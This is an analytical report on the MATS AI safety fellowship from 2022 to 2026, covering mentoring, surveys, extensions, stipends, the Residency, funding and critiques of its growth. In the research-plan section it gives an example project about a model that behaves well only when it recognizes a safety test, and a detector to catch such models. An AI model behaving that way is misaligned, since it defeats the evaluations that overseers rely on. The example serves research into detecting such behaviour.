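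MATS applied this idea through Scholar Support, a coaching service it introduced in Winter 2022-23. In Summer 2023, five coaches helped fellows with planning, productivity and careers, and did not share what they heard with mentors or other evaluators. Meetings were voluntary, and 49 of the 60 fellows booked at least one, but ten fellows accounted for half of the 160 hours of meetings.

By the end of that summer, the Scholar Support team doubted that strict confidentiality did more good than harm, because coaches didn't know what mentors wanted and mentors didn't hear about problems they could have fixed. Two fellows in one stream might also have different coaches, in which case nobody noticed when they had the same difficulty.

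### Research managers

In autumn 2023, MATS tried another system with the mentor Ethan Perez. A staff member met each of his fellows every week and asked about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, then sent him a written summary. Perez said the summaries gave him almost all the value of his own individual check-ins. MATS made this the usual system in Winter 2023-24 and called the staff members research managers.

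Research managers still helped with planning, motivation and disagreements, but they now worked with the mentor as well as the fellow. One mentor replaced group meetings with individual ones after fellows asked for this through their research manager. Another liked being able to learn things that a fellow wouldn't say directly.

That last advantage is what Kidd originally warned about. If fellows know that the research manager reports to their mentor, they may start hiding problems from both. MATS planned to share information only with a fellow's consent, and the research manager who worked with Perez let fellows edit the reports before sending them. These measures help, although a fellow may feel unable to refuse. MATS also kept a separate community manager for emotional support and conflicts, including conflicts with mentors. The arrangement seems a reasonable compromise, since mentors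 can't fix problems they don't know about, and most obstacles to a research project aren't embarrassing to share.

MATS asked fellows how likely they were to recommend Scholar Support in Summer 2023 and research management in Winter 2023-24. Both scored 7.9 out of 10, so the ratings don't show that fellows preferred the new system. The winter survey had answers from 56 of the 63 fellows, 92% of whom had met with a research manager at least once. The median fellow estimated that these meetings had added ten productive hours over ten weeks, and would have accepted a $1,000 grant instead of them.

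Mentors rated research managers 7.7. About 15 mentors seem to have answered, judging from the totals and averages Rocket and colleagues reported. The median mentor valued the research managers' help at $3,000 and thought it had saved or added four productive hours. These figures are guesses about what would have happened without that help. One experienced fellow said they didn't need help staying on track, a mentor said the research manager couldn't answer questions about the extension, and 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested that theirs could use more research experience.

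### When a mentor had little time

Fellows usually liked their mentors, rating them 8.0 out of 10 in Summer 2023 and 8.1 the following winter. In the summer, 61% said at least half of the program's value came from their mentor. In the winter, 38% called mentoring the most valuable part, and half of the others chose their peers.

The unhappy fellows mostly wanted more of their mentor's time or involvement. One worked remotely and, in the last two or three weeks, met their mentor only once a week for 20 to 30 minutes, mostly to report progress. Another's mentor knew the project only in outline, but the fellow got enough help from a colleague, a research manager and other fellows. Some satisfied fellows also wished their mentor had more time.

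Mentors had good reasons to limit their hours. In Winter 2023-24, 95% said supervising one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects, and 20% said it would have left less time for the fellows they already had. Many had hoped mentoring would speed up their own research agenda, but far fewer said it had. MATS thought first-time mentors had expected too much from a ten-week program.

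Research managers were MATS's main answer to this problem, but they saved mentors only four hours over ten weeks, less than half an hour a week. They were more useful for giving fellows help that mentors wouldn't have provided. In the winter survey, 57% of mentors said they probably would not have spent the extra time themselves. A research manager can notice that a fellow is stuck, arrange a meeting or help write a plan, but usually can't judge whether an experiment in an unfamiliar field is worth doing.

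For Summer 2024, MATS planned to hire three or four more research managers and to look for people with research experience. It also bought enough CodeSignal tests to screen applicants before mentors read their applications, which would save mentors time even if the scores did little to predict who would do good research. More importantly, the number of mentors grew faster than the number of fellows, which made it easier to give each fellow enough attention, as long as the new mentors were not even busier than the old ones.

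## 2022 to 2024, the phases from training to extension

### Online training

In the early cohorts, fellows first studied alignment part-time from home. The training for Winter 2022-23 lasted six weeks, at 10 to 20 hours a week. The organizers planned to combine a shared curriculum with reading lists from individual mentors, so that people from different fields could follow one another's research.

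By Summer 2023 the training had shrunk to four weeks. The shared curriculum was Alignment 201, a more advanced follow-up to the introductory Cambridge course, which fellows discussed with a teaching assistant in four meetings. About a quarter of the 69 trainees attended none of the meetings, and only about 15% attended all four. Rocket, Gil and colleagues thought attendance was low probably because many mentors had assigned their own reading and some had told fellows to give Alignment 201 lower priority.

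Fellows rated the course 6.8 out of 10 on average, with a net promoter score of −18. This score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 when asked how likely they are to recommend something, minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. One fellow found the discussions too elementary, while another wanted a slower pace.

MATS dropped the general training phase for Winter 2023-24, citing a lack of time and the fellows' feedback. Rocket and colleagues also argued that Alignment 201 was a poor fit. The course had to suit people who studied remotely, had little time, and wanted many different careers, whereas MATS fellows would work full-time in the same place. Nanda kept his own month of training because he used it to choose his fellows. MATS paid 24 of his trainees $4,800 each but couldn't afford to pay the other 15.

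Fellows now studied the shared curriculum during the main program. In each of the first seven weeks, they had a reading list and a 60- to 90-minute discussion on a question of strategy, such as how hard alignment is, what AI companies are doing, or which government measures would reduce the risk. Fellows were expected to attend unless they opted out. The median fellow went to four of the seven discussions, and 57% would have preferred fewer. One fellow said the reading and discussion took about half a day, which became harder to spare as deadlines approached.

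MATS had replaced a course that many fellows skipped with one that took time from their research, so it decided to make the discussions voluntary in the next cohort. This was probably the right choice, since mentors were already telling fellows what to read, and fellows who had followed the field for years found some of the material basic.

### The weeks in Berkeley

The main program lasted eight weeks in Summer 2023 and ten weeks the following winter. In the summer, most fellows worked in an office next to Constellation, a Berkeley workspace where many AI safety researchers are based. In the winter they lived and worked at Lighthaven, a renovated inn with six buildings. MATS worried that fellows who lived at the office would work too much, but of the 56 who answered a survey, 44 said they had worked the right amount, eight said too much and four said too little. Some mentors were less happy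 with the arrangement, and one complained of having to meet fellows on a couch in a public area.

That summer, MATS held 23 seminars in eight weeks, along with nine workshops, weekly sessions of five-minute talks, and social events. The seminars introduced fellows to research outside their own stream, but average attendance was low and MATS concluded that it had held too many. It also sent so many announcements that, at least once, a sizable share of the fellows didn't know about an imminent deadline.

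MATS held only 12 seminars in the winter, even though the program was two weeks longer. Fellows rated them 6.8 out of 10, where 10 meant a talk had significantly changed their research interests or priorities. Fellows found the seminar better than expected in a third of the ratings and worse in 23%. The workshops were more practical, with topics including burnout and efficient ways to run experiments on language models.

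### The research plan and the final talk

Each fellow's two formal assignments were a written research plan and a talk. MATS did not require a finished paper by the end of the main program, but it expected fellows who stayed for the extension to turn their projects into publications during that phase.

The research plan was due halfway through the main program and had three parts. Fellows first described a threat model, a specific way AI could cause harm. They then explained, in a theory of change, how their research would make that harm less likely. Finally, they set out a project with concrete goals and deadlines. For example, a fellow might worry that a model would behave well only when it recognizes a safety test. The theory of change might be that a reliable detector would let developers avoid releasing such a model. The project might then be to train several models to behave this way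 and test whether a proposed detector identifies them.

MATS used the plans to teach fellows to think about the purpose of their research, to help choose people for the extension, and to make grant proposals easier to write. Many fellows reused parts of their plans when they applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. Thomas Larsen, the former fellow, was by then a grantmaker there and held workshops on how the fund made decisions.

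Seven alumni and a MATS staff member graded the summer plans. The average was 74 out of 100, and fellows lost the most points on the threat model and theory of change. Ten alumni graded the winter plans. The median score was 15 out of 20 for the threat model and 32 out of 40 for each of the other two parts, and the median total was 76.

Rocket and colleagues took the winter grades as evidence that most fellows could form and present a research plan effectively. The grades show that most fellows could satisfy experienced readers who shared MATS's idea of a good plan. They don't show that fellows with better plans later did better research, which would require comparing the grades with later results. The summer average is also an unreliable measure of ability because some fellows who already had funding or did not intend to apply for the extension neglected the assignment.

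Work on the plan also took time away from the research it described. In Summer 2023, some mentors encouraged their fellows to put research first and spend less time on the plan. In the comments on the winter report, a MATS staff member said fellows were ["incredibly time crunched"](Rocket and colleagues) during the ten weeks.

The assignment was most worthwhile for fellows who needed a grant, since they would have had to write much of the same material anyway. Fellows who already had funding or other plans for the autumn got little from it except the graders' comments.

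At the end of the program, fellows gave ten-minute talks to one another and to local AI safety researchers. In the winter, MATS spread the talks over two days so that none overlapped, and devoted the first day to interpretability. The audience graded each talk, with 50 points for what the fellow had done, 30 for why it mattered and 20 for style. The average was 86 out of 100 in both cohorts. Many of the graders were other fellows, who had reason to grade generously, so the scores are more useful as feedback to the speaker than as a measure of the research.

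### How much fellows improved

MATS wanted fellows to improve in depth (technical skill in their own area), breadth (knowledge of the wider field), and taste (judgment about which research to pursue and when to give up on it). It also asked fellows about their theories of change. The table gives their average answers.

| Skill | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 7.2 out of 10 for improvement | up 1.53 points |
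| Breadth | up 1.75 points | up 1.93 points |
| Taste | 6.9 out of 10 for improvement | up 1.35 points |
| Theory of change | 5.9 out of 10 for improvement | up 1.25 points |

The table's two kinds of figures are not comparable. For the points gained, fellows rated their ability from 1 to 10 at the beginning and again at the end, without seeing their first answer. The other summer figures come from a single question at the end about how much they had improved. On the 10-point scale for breadth, a 10 meant that fellows could discuss any major alignment organization's agenda well enough that its own researchers would consider them fluent in it. For taste, a 10 meant that they could lead a research team, and a 5 meant that they could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction.

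Only breadth was measured the same way in both cohorts, and its slightly larger gain in the winter may not mean that fellows learned more. In the summer, fellows gave their first rating after the online training, so the gain leaves out whatever they had learned from Alignment 201. In the winter, the discussion groups took place between the two ratings, so the gain includes whatever fellows learned in them.

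Some fellows also gave themselves lower scores at the end than at the start, perhaps because they had learned how much they didn't know. If so, the averages understate the improvement. But MATS had no comparison group, and many fellows would have learned something without it. In Summer 2023, half said they might otherwise have done independent research and 46% said they might have studied on their own. The summer question about depth did ask fellows to compare themselves with how they would have been after a summer without MATS, but they could only guess.

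Mentors also rated their fellows, but only once in the winter program, halfway through, so their scores don't measure progress. Their average ratings ranged from 6.9 for breadth to 7.4 for depth, and they generally rated the fellows higher than the fellows rated themselves. They thought that 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, and that 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. These predictions are encouraging because the mentors know the field, but the mentors had also chosen the fellows and may have been biased in their favor.

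The evidence on grant writing is better because an outside organization made the funding decisions. At the start of the winter program, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. The Long-Term Future Fund then approved 30 of the 42 who applied for extension funding. It is unknown how many of the same people would have succeeded before the program.

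MATS acknowledged that these surveys could not show how much good the program had done. In a reply to comments on the Summer 2023 report, it said a fellow's impact was hard to judge until three to twelve months after the program. It also thought the top one to five fellows might account for most of the impact, in which case the average improvement across 60 people would not reflect most of it.

At the end of the Summer 2023 program, 75% of fellows said their publication record was an obstacle to a successful career in alignment, more than at the start. In the winter program, fewer fellows said this at the end than at the start, but it was still the most common obstacle.

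### Who could stay for the extension

MATS's executives chose which fellows would continue. They considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the research plan, and whether the fellow had found funding elsewhere, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. A grant paid for the fellow's research, and MATS also valued it as an outside opinion on whether the research was good.

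That opinion was not fully independent of the other evidence. Fellows reused their research plans in grant applications, and a grantmaker might consult the same mentor who was advising MATS. A fellow with an enthusiastic mentor and a persuasive plan could therefore do well on all three criteria, and a mentor who underrated a fellow could hurt their chances on more than one.

In Summer 2023, 33 of the 60 fellows applied for the extension and MATS accepted 25, or 42% of the cohort. The following winter, 50 of the 63 fellows applied and MATS accepted 36, or 57% of the cohort. The extension grew because more fellows applied; the acceptance rate among applicants fell slightly, from 76% to 72%.

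Outside money seems to have been close to a requirement. Besides the 30 winter fellows who won grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, five had arrived at MATS with grants they could use for the extension. That makes 35, almost the number MATS accepted, though the two groups may not have been identical.

### From Conjecture to LISA

The extension began in London, where Conjecture provided the office. For Winter 2022-23, the organizers planned two-month extensions in Berkeley or London. *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* advertised a four-month extension, "likely in London". Later extensions were roughly as long. The one for Winter 2024-25 was due to run from April 14 to August 2, 2025, with London as the default location.

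Henning Bartsch wrote in *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* that fellows from outside the United States could get a visa for up to six months of independent research in the UK, while US rules typically limited visits to three months. London was also convenient for some fellows because their mentors worked in British time zones.

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research center, opened in September 2023 and became the extension's main base. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, lists Kidd and Smith as members of the center's team. The center also housed research organizations such as Apollo Research and training programs such as BlueDot Impact. Of the 25 fellows MATS accepted from Summer 2023, 16 worked at LISA, two at FAR Labs in Berkeley and seven remotely.

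Henry Sleight of MATS wrote in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that this extension "would not have been possible without LISA". He also sat on LISA's advisory board, so he was not neutral. But MATS had only one staff member in London at the time, and running an office for 16 people would have been difficult without help.

LISA also gave fellows colleagues outside their own stream. Nanda said two of his fellows, Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall, used LISA as their office during MATS. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, Joseph Miller, an engineer at the research organization FAR AI, described asking Conmy directly about a paper whose results Miller was trying to build on. In a fundraising post, LISA credited residents in the MATS extension with helping to develop new research agendas, including the use of sparse autoencoders.

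Near the start of the Spring 2024 extension, Rocket and colleagues put the share of fellows at LISA at 56%, but Bartsch later gave 45%, with another 45% working remotely. Some fellows who had planned to use the office probably stayed away. Of those who signed up for it, 17% spent little or no time there. Fellows who worked remotely mostly cited visas or personal reasons.

LISA billed fellows individually for their desks, which created extra paperwork for everyone. LISA relied on some of the same funders as MATS. Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of about $1.6 million in March 2025 for LISA's general costs, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

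### What four more months allowed

Fellows told Bartsch that they had only begun to build momentum during the ten weeks and were far from publishable results. They had spent much of that time learning about the field, choosing a question and getting their first experiments working. The extension let them finish the experiments, check the results and write them up, with fewer events to attend. One fellow, Sara Price, called it "the most valuable part of MATS" because it gave her more time to explore independently and work with people from other streams.

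The schedule also helped fellows meet conference deadlines. In Spring 2024, the main program ended in mid-March and the extension began on April 1. Papers for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, were due on May 22, and a workshop on mechanistic interpretability had a deadline a week later. A fellow who wasn't ready to publish in March could spend about seven weeks of the extension finishing a paper and still have two months to revise it or start something else.

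About 75% of fellows published their results as a paper, forum post or code. Bartsch gave the share who had a paper accepted once as 57% of those who published, which would be about 43% of all fellows, and once as 57% of all fellows. The samples were also small, with 16 people answering the survey at the end of the extension and 18 taking part in the follow-up about five months later. Those who had published may have been more willing to reply.

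MATS had also selected these fellows partly for their mentors' support and the quality of their plans, so they were more likely than the rest of the cohort to publish even without the extra months. But their account of what those months were for is convincing, because a fellow with a promising result after ten weeks may still need to repeat the experiment on other models, rule out simpler explanations and answer a reviewer's objections.

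Fellows in the extension were evenly divided between those who fell short of their original goals, those who met them and those who exceeded them. Some struggled with motivation or felt isolated, and mentors met with them less often than in Berkeley. In one case, new fellows spent several weeks on work they could have avoided if MATS had introduced them to an earlier fellow whose research they were extending. Bartsch suggested optional milestones tied to conference deadlines, as well as regular meetings to discuss research, especially for fellows working remotely. Fellows had used the extension mainly to finish papers, and MATS had no deliberate process for helping them plan what to do next, so Bartsch also recommended career coaching before they left.

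## 2025 to 2026, larger cohorts, tracks and the Residency

### Three cohorts a year

In the call for its Summer 2025 cohort, MATS described itself as a ten-week program that ran twice a year in Berkeley. The next two cohorts, Winter and Summer 2026, lasted 12 weeks. MATS then added a third cohort for 2026, which runs for ten weeks from September 28 to December 4, and described it as a way to expand its capacity for research and training. The Winter 2027 cohort returns to 12 weeks.

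The calendar probably explains the difference. A 12-week autumn program would have ended on December 18, and the extension starts about two weeks after the main program, so it would have begun around New Year's Day.

The new schedule has 34 weeks of main program a year, compared with 20 under the old one. Longer extensions also increase the number of people MATS supports at once. If each cohort has 100 fellows and 75 stay on, 225 people a year would start an extension. If they stayed for 6 to 12 months, between about 110 and 225 would be in one at any time. That is more people than in the main program, so MATS would spend much of its effort running something like a research institute.

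The program has also changed its full name to "Machine Alignment Transparency and Security", according to its *Frequently asked questions* for Winter 2027, which confirms the name used in the unsigned analysis of the program's data.

### London and visas

London began as the home of the extension and gradually became a second site for the main program. For Winter 2026, according to MATS's older *Frequently Asked Questions*, only a few mentors were based in the UK and might want their fellows there. The London office was also a fallback for people who couldn't get a US visa in time. For Summer 2026, MATS advertised a program that would be in Berkeley, in London or remote, depending on the mentor. By autumn it advertised both cities as sites, though most fellows still go to Berkeley.

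MATS also changed the visas its foreign fellows use to enter the United States. In 2025 it told them to apply for a B-1 business visa or use the visa waiver, which allows a stay of up to 90 days. A 12-week program takes up 84 of those days. MATS now provides J-1 visas, which are meant for exchange programs, but fellows on them have to take part full-time. It offers no visa support for London, so the London office is an alternative only for people who can already enter the UK or get a visa themselves.

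Fellows in the autumn extension will work mainly from London. For Winter 2027, MATS encourages extension fellows to choose Berkeley, London or Washington, DC, and lets them work remotely if their mentor agrees.

### Applying to a track

MATS grouped the Summer 2025 cohort's research into five tracks, but people still applied to individual mentors, who each reviewed applications separately. In 2026, applicants chose a track first. MATS added two tracks for the Autumn 2026 cohort, Founding & Field-Building and Biosecurity, bringing the total to seven.

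The main practical effect of applying by track is that MATS now screens applicants before mentors see them. This became almost unavoidable once about 2,200 people were applying to a single cohort. For Winter 2027, the first form asks for two answers of about 200 to 600 words each and includes a test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Empirical applicants who advance may then face a coding assessment that takes three to five hours. MATS says its standardized assessments measure the skills "most predictive of success" for certain tracks. That claim needs evidence, because scores on its earlier coding test had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The newer tests include research judgment and may work better, but a central test that predicts badly does more damage than one mentor's bad question, because applicants who fail it never reach any mentor in that track.

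MATS also stopped letting applicants choose among mentors when several want them. The matching process now produces a single offer. This avoids the delays that come when one person holds several, but applicants have to rank streams without knowing which mentors want them.

In Summer 2026, mentors from several organizations shared a "megastream", which fellows entered through a single application, with the choice of mentor left until after the program started. MATS described an opening session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere would pitch projects. Fellows then had about a week to try some of them before stating their preferences, and started on their assigned projects in the second week. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, an "Anthropic Stream" used nearly the same system that autumn. Fellows can learn a lot about a project by trying it, but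 the trial week takes up a tenth of a ten-week program.

MATS bans applicants from using language models to write any part of the application unless a particular test allows it. The program says it monitors for this and may disqualify applicants.

### Extensions of 6 to 12 months

In Winter 2024-25, MATS's *Program Overview* still described a four-month extension that depended on outside funding. For Summer 2025, MATS lengthened the extension to 6 to 12 months and said it would choose scholars for it largely on mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of research plans. By the Summer 2026 call, MATS advertised the extension as fully funded. MATS now arranges the stipend, housing and compute itself.

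This is a big improvement for fellows, who no longer have to spend part of a short program writing grant proposals and worrying about future income. But it also removes an outside check on their proposals. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down 12 of the 42 fellows who applied in Winter 2023-24, whereas now MATS recruits the fellows, selects them for the extension and pays them. Double-blind review guards against favoritism toward particular fellows, but it doesn't replace a grantmaker who can compare their work with proposals from outside MATS.

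MATS has reported the acceptance rate for extensions both as a share of all fellows and as a share of those who applied. In its autumn announcement, MATS said that over 80% of fellows receive an extension, but it gave the rate as roughly 80% of applicants on its website and more than 80% of applicants in the Winter 2027 call. The two measures would agree only if nearly every fellow applied. According to the Summer 2026 call, about 75% of fellows continue, which fits an 80% acceptance rate if 94% of them apply. The 75% figure is therefore probably a better guide to a fellow's chances at the start of the program. It is still well above the 57% who continued from Winter 2023-24, when fewer people applied and most needed a grant.

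### Stipends and compute budgets

MATS has advertised stipends as totals, monthly rates and weekly rates, so the table gives them all as weekly rates. It leaves out the part-time online training and the cohorts between early 2023 and Summer 2025. The 2022 figures come from *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* and *SERI MATS Program*.

| Cohort | Stipend as advertised | Stipend per week | Compute per week |
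|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | $16,000 for 8 weeks | $2,000 | |
| Winter 2022-23 | $16,000 for 8 weeks | $2,000 | |
| Summer 2025 | $12,000 for 10 weeks | $1,200 | |
| Winter 2026 | $14,400 for 12 weeks | $1,200 | $1,000 |
| Summer 2026 | $15,000 for 12 weeks | $1,250 | $1,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month for 10 weeks | $1,250 | $2,000 |
| Winter 2027 | $1,600 a week for 12 weeks | $1,600 | up to $2,000 or $4,000 |

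The calls for 2022 and Summer 2025 included no compute figure, though the Summer 2025 call offered computing resources. The compute figure for Winter 2026 is the least reliable in the table because it comes from text on Longterm Wiki labeled as AI-generated. For Winter 2027, the lower limit is for non-technical streams and the higher limit is for technical streams. MATS lists a single total of $24,000 for that cohort on its home page, which matches the lower limit.

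MATS counts a month as four weeks when calculating stipends. Its Winter 2027 call offered $6,400 a month, listed in its FAQ as $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for 12 weeks. On the same basis, the autumn stipend of $5,000 a month comes to $12,500 for ten weeks. *MATS Program Autumn 2026 ($12.5k stipend)* (Ogar, 2026), a listing on a website that advertises fellowships, gives the same total.

Fellows in Winter 2027 will still receive 20% less a week than those in 2022, before adjusting for inflation. The compute budget has grown much faster than the stipend. It was worth less than the stipend in Summer 2026, but technical fellows in Winter 2027 can spend up to two and a half times their stipend on compute. Experiments on large models are expensive, so the larger compute budget probably affects what fellows can study more than a higher stipend would.

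For a six-month extension after the Autumn 2026 program, MATS offered fellows a stipend of $7,680 a month and $8,000 a month in compute.

| | Stipend | Compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main program, 10 weeks | $12,500 | $20,000 | $32,500 |
| Extension, 6 months | $46,080 | $48,000 | $94,080 |
| Both | $58,580 | $68,000 | $126,580 |

Less than half of this is the fellow's income, and the fellow may owe tax on it. The rest pays for experiments, and a fellow who does mostly theoretical work might use little of it. If MATS also counts extension months as four weeks, half a year contains 6.5 of them, and the total rises to $134,420. The total excludes housing, meals and travel during the main program. MATS says it also funds housing in the extension, but it may intend the higher stipend to cover the rent.

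The extension's stipend and compute therefore cost about three times as much as the main program's. Kidd's figure of $40,800 for each additional fellow can't include an extension on these terms, because six months of stipend alone is more than that.

### The Residency

In August 2026, MATS announced the Residency, which supports researchers pursuing their own agendas for 6 to 24 months. It will take up to 30 residents a year, in three intakes. Applications for the first intake were open from August 25 to October 31. MATS planned to interview or test shortlisted applicants in the first week of December and make final offers late that month, with the first residents starting in early 2027.

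Residents choose one of three tracks, which MATS describes in *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*. Bridge is for experienced people who want to move into AI safety, or shift their focus within it, and need time to learn the field and build up relevant work. MATS's examples include professors on sabbatical, epidemiologists, lawyers and experts on safety-critical systems. Newcomers begin with an orientation week and a short project that applies their expertise to AI safety. The track lasts 6 to 24 months, and a "Placement Desk" helps residents find their next job.

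Anchor offers one- to two-year staff researcher positions to people who already have an independent research program but no obvious place to pursue it. A 12-month review guides the second year. From the second block of research onward, residents also check in with a peer every two weeks.

Incubation is for people starting a new research agenda or an organization to carry it out, and teams can apply. Applicants have to write a plan for the first 90 days, including the evidence that would make them change course or stop. This is a good requirement because founders find it much easier to say what would count as failure before they have spent a year on an idea. Applicants also have to explain how they would handle results that could be dangerous to publish. A workshop at the end of the first block helps them prepare to raise money.

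A block typically lasts 12 weeks, though a Bridge resident on a tight schedule can have a shorter first block. At the end of each block, the Residency team reviews progress and gives feedback that shapes the resources for the next one. MATS describes the advisors as "a resource, not a line of oversight", so residents can choose whether to show them any work between reviews.

The table compares the Residency with the extension offered to Autumn 2026 fellows.

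| | Extension | Residency |
|---|---|---|
| Open to | Fellows who have done the main program | Experienced researchers, including MATS alumni |
| Length | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 24 months |
| Pay | $7,680 a month | $155,000 to $285,000 a year, plus benefits |
| Compute | $8,000 a month | No preset cap |
| Guidance | A mentor | Advisors, and a review after each block |

Over 12 months, the extension stipend comes to $92,160, so even the lowest Residency salary is about two-thirds higher. The greater difference is that residents have no mentor and propose their own projects, while extension fellows are usually finishing a project that an experienced researcher helped choose and has followed for months. Residents also need to spend only a third of their time at a MATS office. This arrangement suits senior people who would not join a program for newcomers. In 2023, MATS said that about 10% of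 its fellows had already finished a doctorate and held a postdoctoral post, and that it wanted more of them.

The Residency also lets MATS grow without finding a mentor for every new researcher. The organizers had called mentors' time the program's main limit in 2022. Someone must still judge whether each project is worth continuing, and the Residency staff and their advisors do this at the end of each block. Their reviews will matter most for Anchor and Incubation residents, because few other experts may be able to assess those residents' ideas.

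MATS says applicants do not need a doctorate or many publications, and asks for one sample of their best work. If that work is confidential, their referees can vouch for it instead. MATS is especially interested in research on automating alignment work safely, on evaluations and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and on AI agents that act on their own or with other agents. Residency applicants may use AI tools if they disclose it, unlike applicants to the main program.

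### Who pays for the expansion

According to the older FAQ, AI Safety Support, which had received some of the early grants from Open Philanthropy, would still pay the stipends of Winter 2026 fellows. Since 2024, MATS has also received large gifts in its own name, and those it lists for 2025 total about $20.9 million.

The new terms could cost much more than that. Three cohorts a year of 100 fellows on the autumn terms, with 75 from each going on to a six-month extension, would cost about $31 million a year in stipends and compute if fellows used their full compute budgets. That excludes housing, offices and staff. Thirty residents employed for a full year would add between $4.7 million and $8.6 million in salaries. The total may be lower, because many fellows won't use all their compute, but MATS probably couldn't keep these promises on the roughly $6.2 million it received in 2024.

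Nearly all of the 2025 money came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Good Ventures makes grants on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, so the gifts may well reflect one organization's judgment. Repeated and growing grants are a sign of strong confidence from a funder that has followed the program since 2021. But they don't show how MATS compares with other ways to spend the money, and the expansion would be in trouble if that funder changed its mind.

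At least one other grant advisor has been less keen on this kind of work. The blogger thezvi (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he gave low priority to all talent development when he advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many AI safety groups. He saw plenty of good direct work to pay for and expected others to fund training. He was judging the whole category rather than MATS itself, and he warned that he had too little time to investigate every promising application seriously.

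He also gave the best argument against his own position, which is that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon have much more money to give away, and the field would then need more people and projects to spend it on. But another of his points may matter more for a small donor. He thinks opportunities that are both excellent and easy to recognize are probably getting funded already. MATS is well known and has a very large donor, so a small gift may do more good at a group that few people have heard of.

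### The objection to growth

By 2023, critics of AI safety training programs worried that the field was growing too fast. They thought it might produce more researchers than there were jobs, lower the quality of its thinking by admitting too many naive or deferential people, and train people who would go on to do capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. In May 2023, MATS replied that these were real concerns and explained how it tried to address them.

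On jobs, MATS pointed out that alumni were starting organizations that hired other people, and said it expected more funders to enter the field. On deference, it said fellows had far more contact with one another than with their mentors, lived with people from other streams, and had to defend their own theory of change in a research plan. Its motto for mentors' views was "download but don't defer". On capabilities, it argued that most fellows already had a technical background and would have worked in AI anyway.

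MATS also estimated that one additional typical fellow in safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. It argued that even if a cohort produced one to five capabilities researchers, which it considered very unlikely, the other fellows would do far more good.

Suppose the program moves *s* people into safety who would not otherwise have worked there, and *c* people into capabilities. If one safety researcher makes up for *r* capabilities researchers, the program does more good than harm when

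*r* × *s* > *c*

If the maximum of five people in a cohort of 60 go into capabilities and the other 55 go into safety, the comparison with *r* at 5 is 275 to 5. Many of the 55 would have worked on safety without MATS, but even if the program changed the path of only ten, the comparison is 50 to 5, which still clearly favors the program. Doubling the cohort to 120 doubles both numbers if the proportions hold, so size alone doesn't invalidate the argument.

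But *r* may fall as the field grows, because more safety researchers would leave fewer easy problems. MATS had justified its estimate by saying that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety still had plenty of easy problems left. If progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, doubling the safety field while capabilities stays the same size would halve *r*, from 5 to 2.5. In the more cautious example, *r* would have to fall to 0.5 before the harm matched the good. For that to happen, the safety field would have to grow tenfold relative to capabilities, far more than MATS could have caused by training around 630 people.

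The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on typical researchers. MATS thought that the best one to five fellows in a cohort might account for most of its impact, and the harm could be concentrated in the same way. If one of the five who went into capabilities had as much impact as 100 typical researchers, the cautious comparison would become 50 to 104, and the program would do more harm than good. An exceptional safety researcher could reverse this, so the result depends mainly on whether a few very talented people go into safety or capabilities.

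The argument also depends on the assumption that every safety job does good. MATS says people in the Anthropic stream often end up at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. A safety researcher at an AI company may make its models less dangerous, but may also make them more useful and easier to sell. Someone who thinks the second effect is large should lower *r*, or even count some of these jobs as harmful, and the argument gives them no reason to think otherwise.

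I expect the ratio argument to hold at MATS's present size for someone who accepts its view of safety work, but several of the safeguards MATS described in 2023 are now weaker. MATS then advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety websites, job boards and Slack groups, though it had begun to try social media. In 2026, it advertised the autumn program on mailing lists for discrete mathematics and for researchers who work with language data. In 2023, it required knowledge equivalent to an introductory safety course, but it now requires no previous experience. It also considered its demanding application a barrier to people with little interest in safety, but in January 2026 it said that it had shortened the form and that most people finished it in one to two hours. Applicants who advance must still answer questions from particular streams.

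Wider advertising weakens the claim that fellows would have gone into AI anyway. If a mathematician who had never considered the field joins MATS, the program is more clearly responsible for the outcome, whether that is a gain because they take up alignment or a loss because they end up improving an AI company's next product.

MATS shows little sign of having lowered its standards to fill places. It accepted about 15% of applicants in 2023 and between 5% and 6% for Summer 2026, though more weak applications could explain part of the drop. It also became more selective about mentors. In 2023 it turned down only about two, but for Summer 2025 it had 115 prospective mentors and ran the program with 57. For Summer 2026 it announced nearly as many mentors as fellows, so each mentor should have had fewer people to supervise than in earlier years. In its Summer 2026 call, MATS reported that participants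 had rated the previous program, probably Summer 2025, 9.4 out of 10 on average, though that rating does not measure the program's effect on AI safety.

The worry about jobs is harder to dismiss. With three cohorts of 100, MATS would train about 300 people a year for a field it had estimated at roughly 500 technical researchers only a few years earlier. A funded extension of up to a year also delays when they need a job, so a job shortage could take longer to show. MATS listed alumni who were "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab" among the people the Bridge track could help, which suggests that some good researchers already have to wait.

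In the comments on its 2023 reply, MATS said how fast the field should grow depends partly on how soon powerful AI will arrive. If it is close, many people need to work on different problems at once, because waiting for a small group to finish its research could take too long. With more time, the same growth is harder to justify, because a smaller field could develop its ideas more carefully and train newcomers as it learned which approaches worked.

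## What the streams have studied, 2021 to 2026

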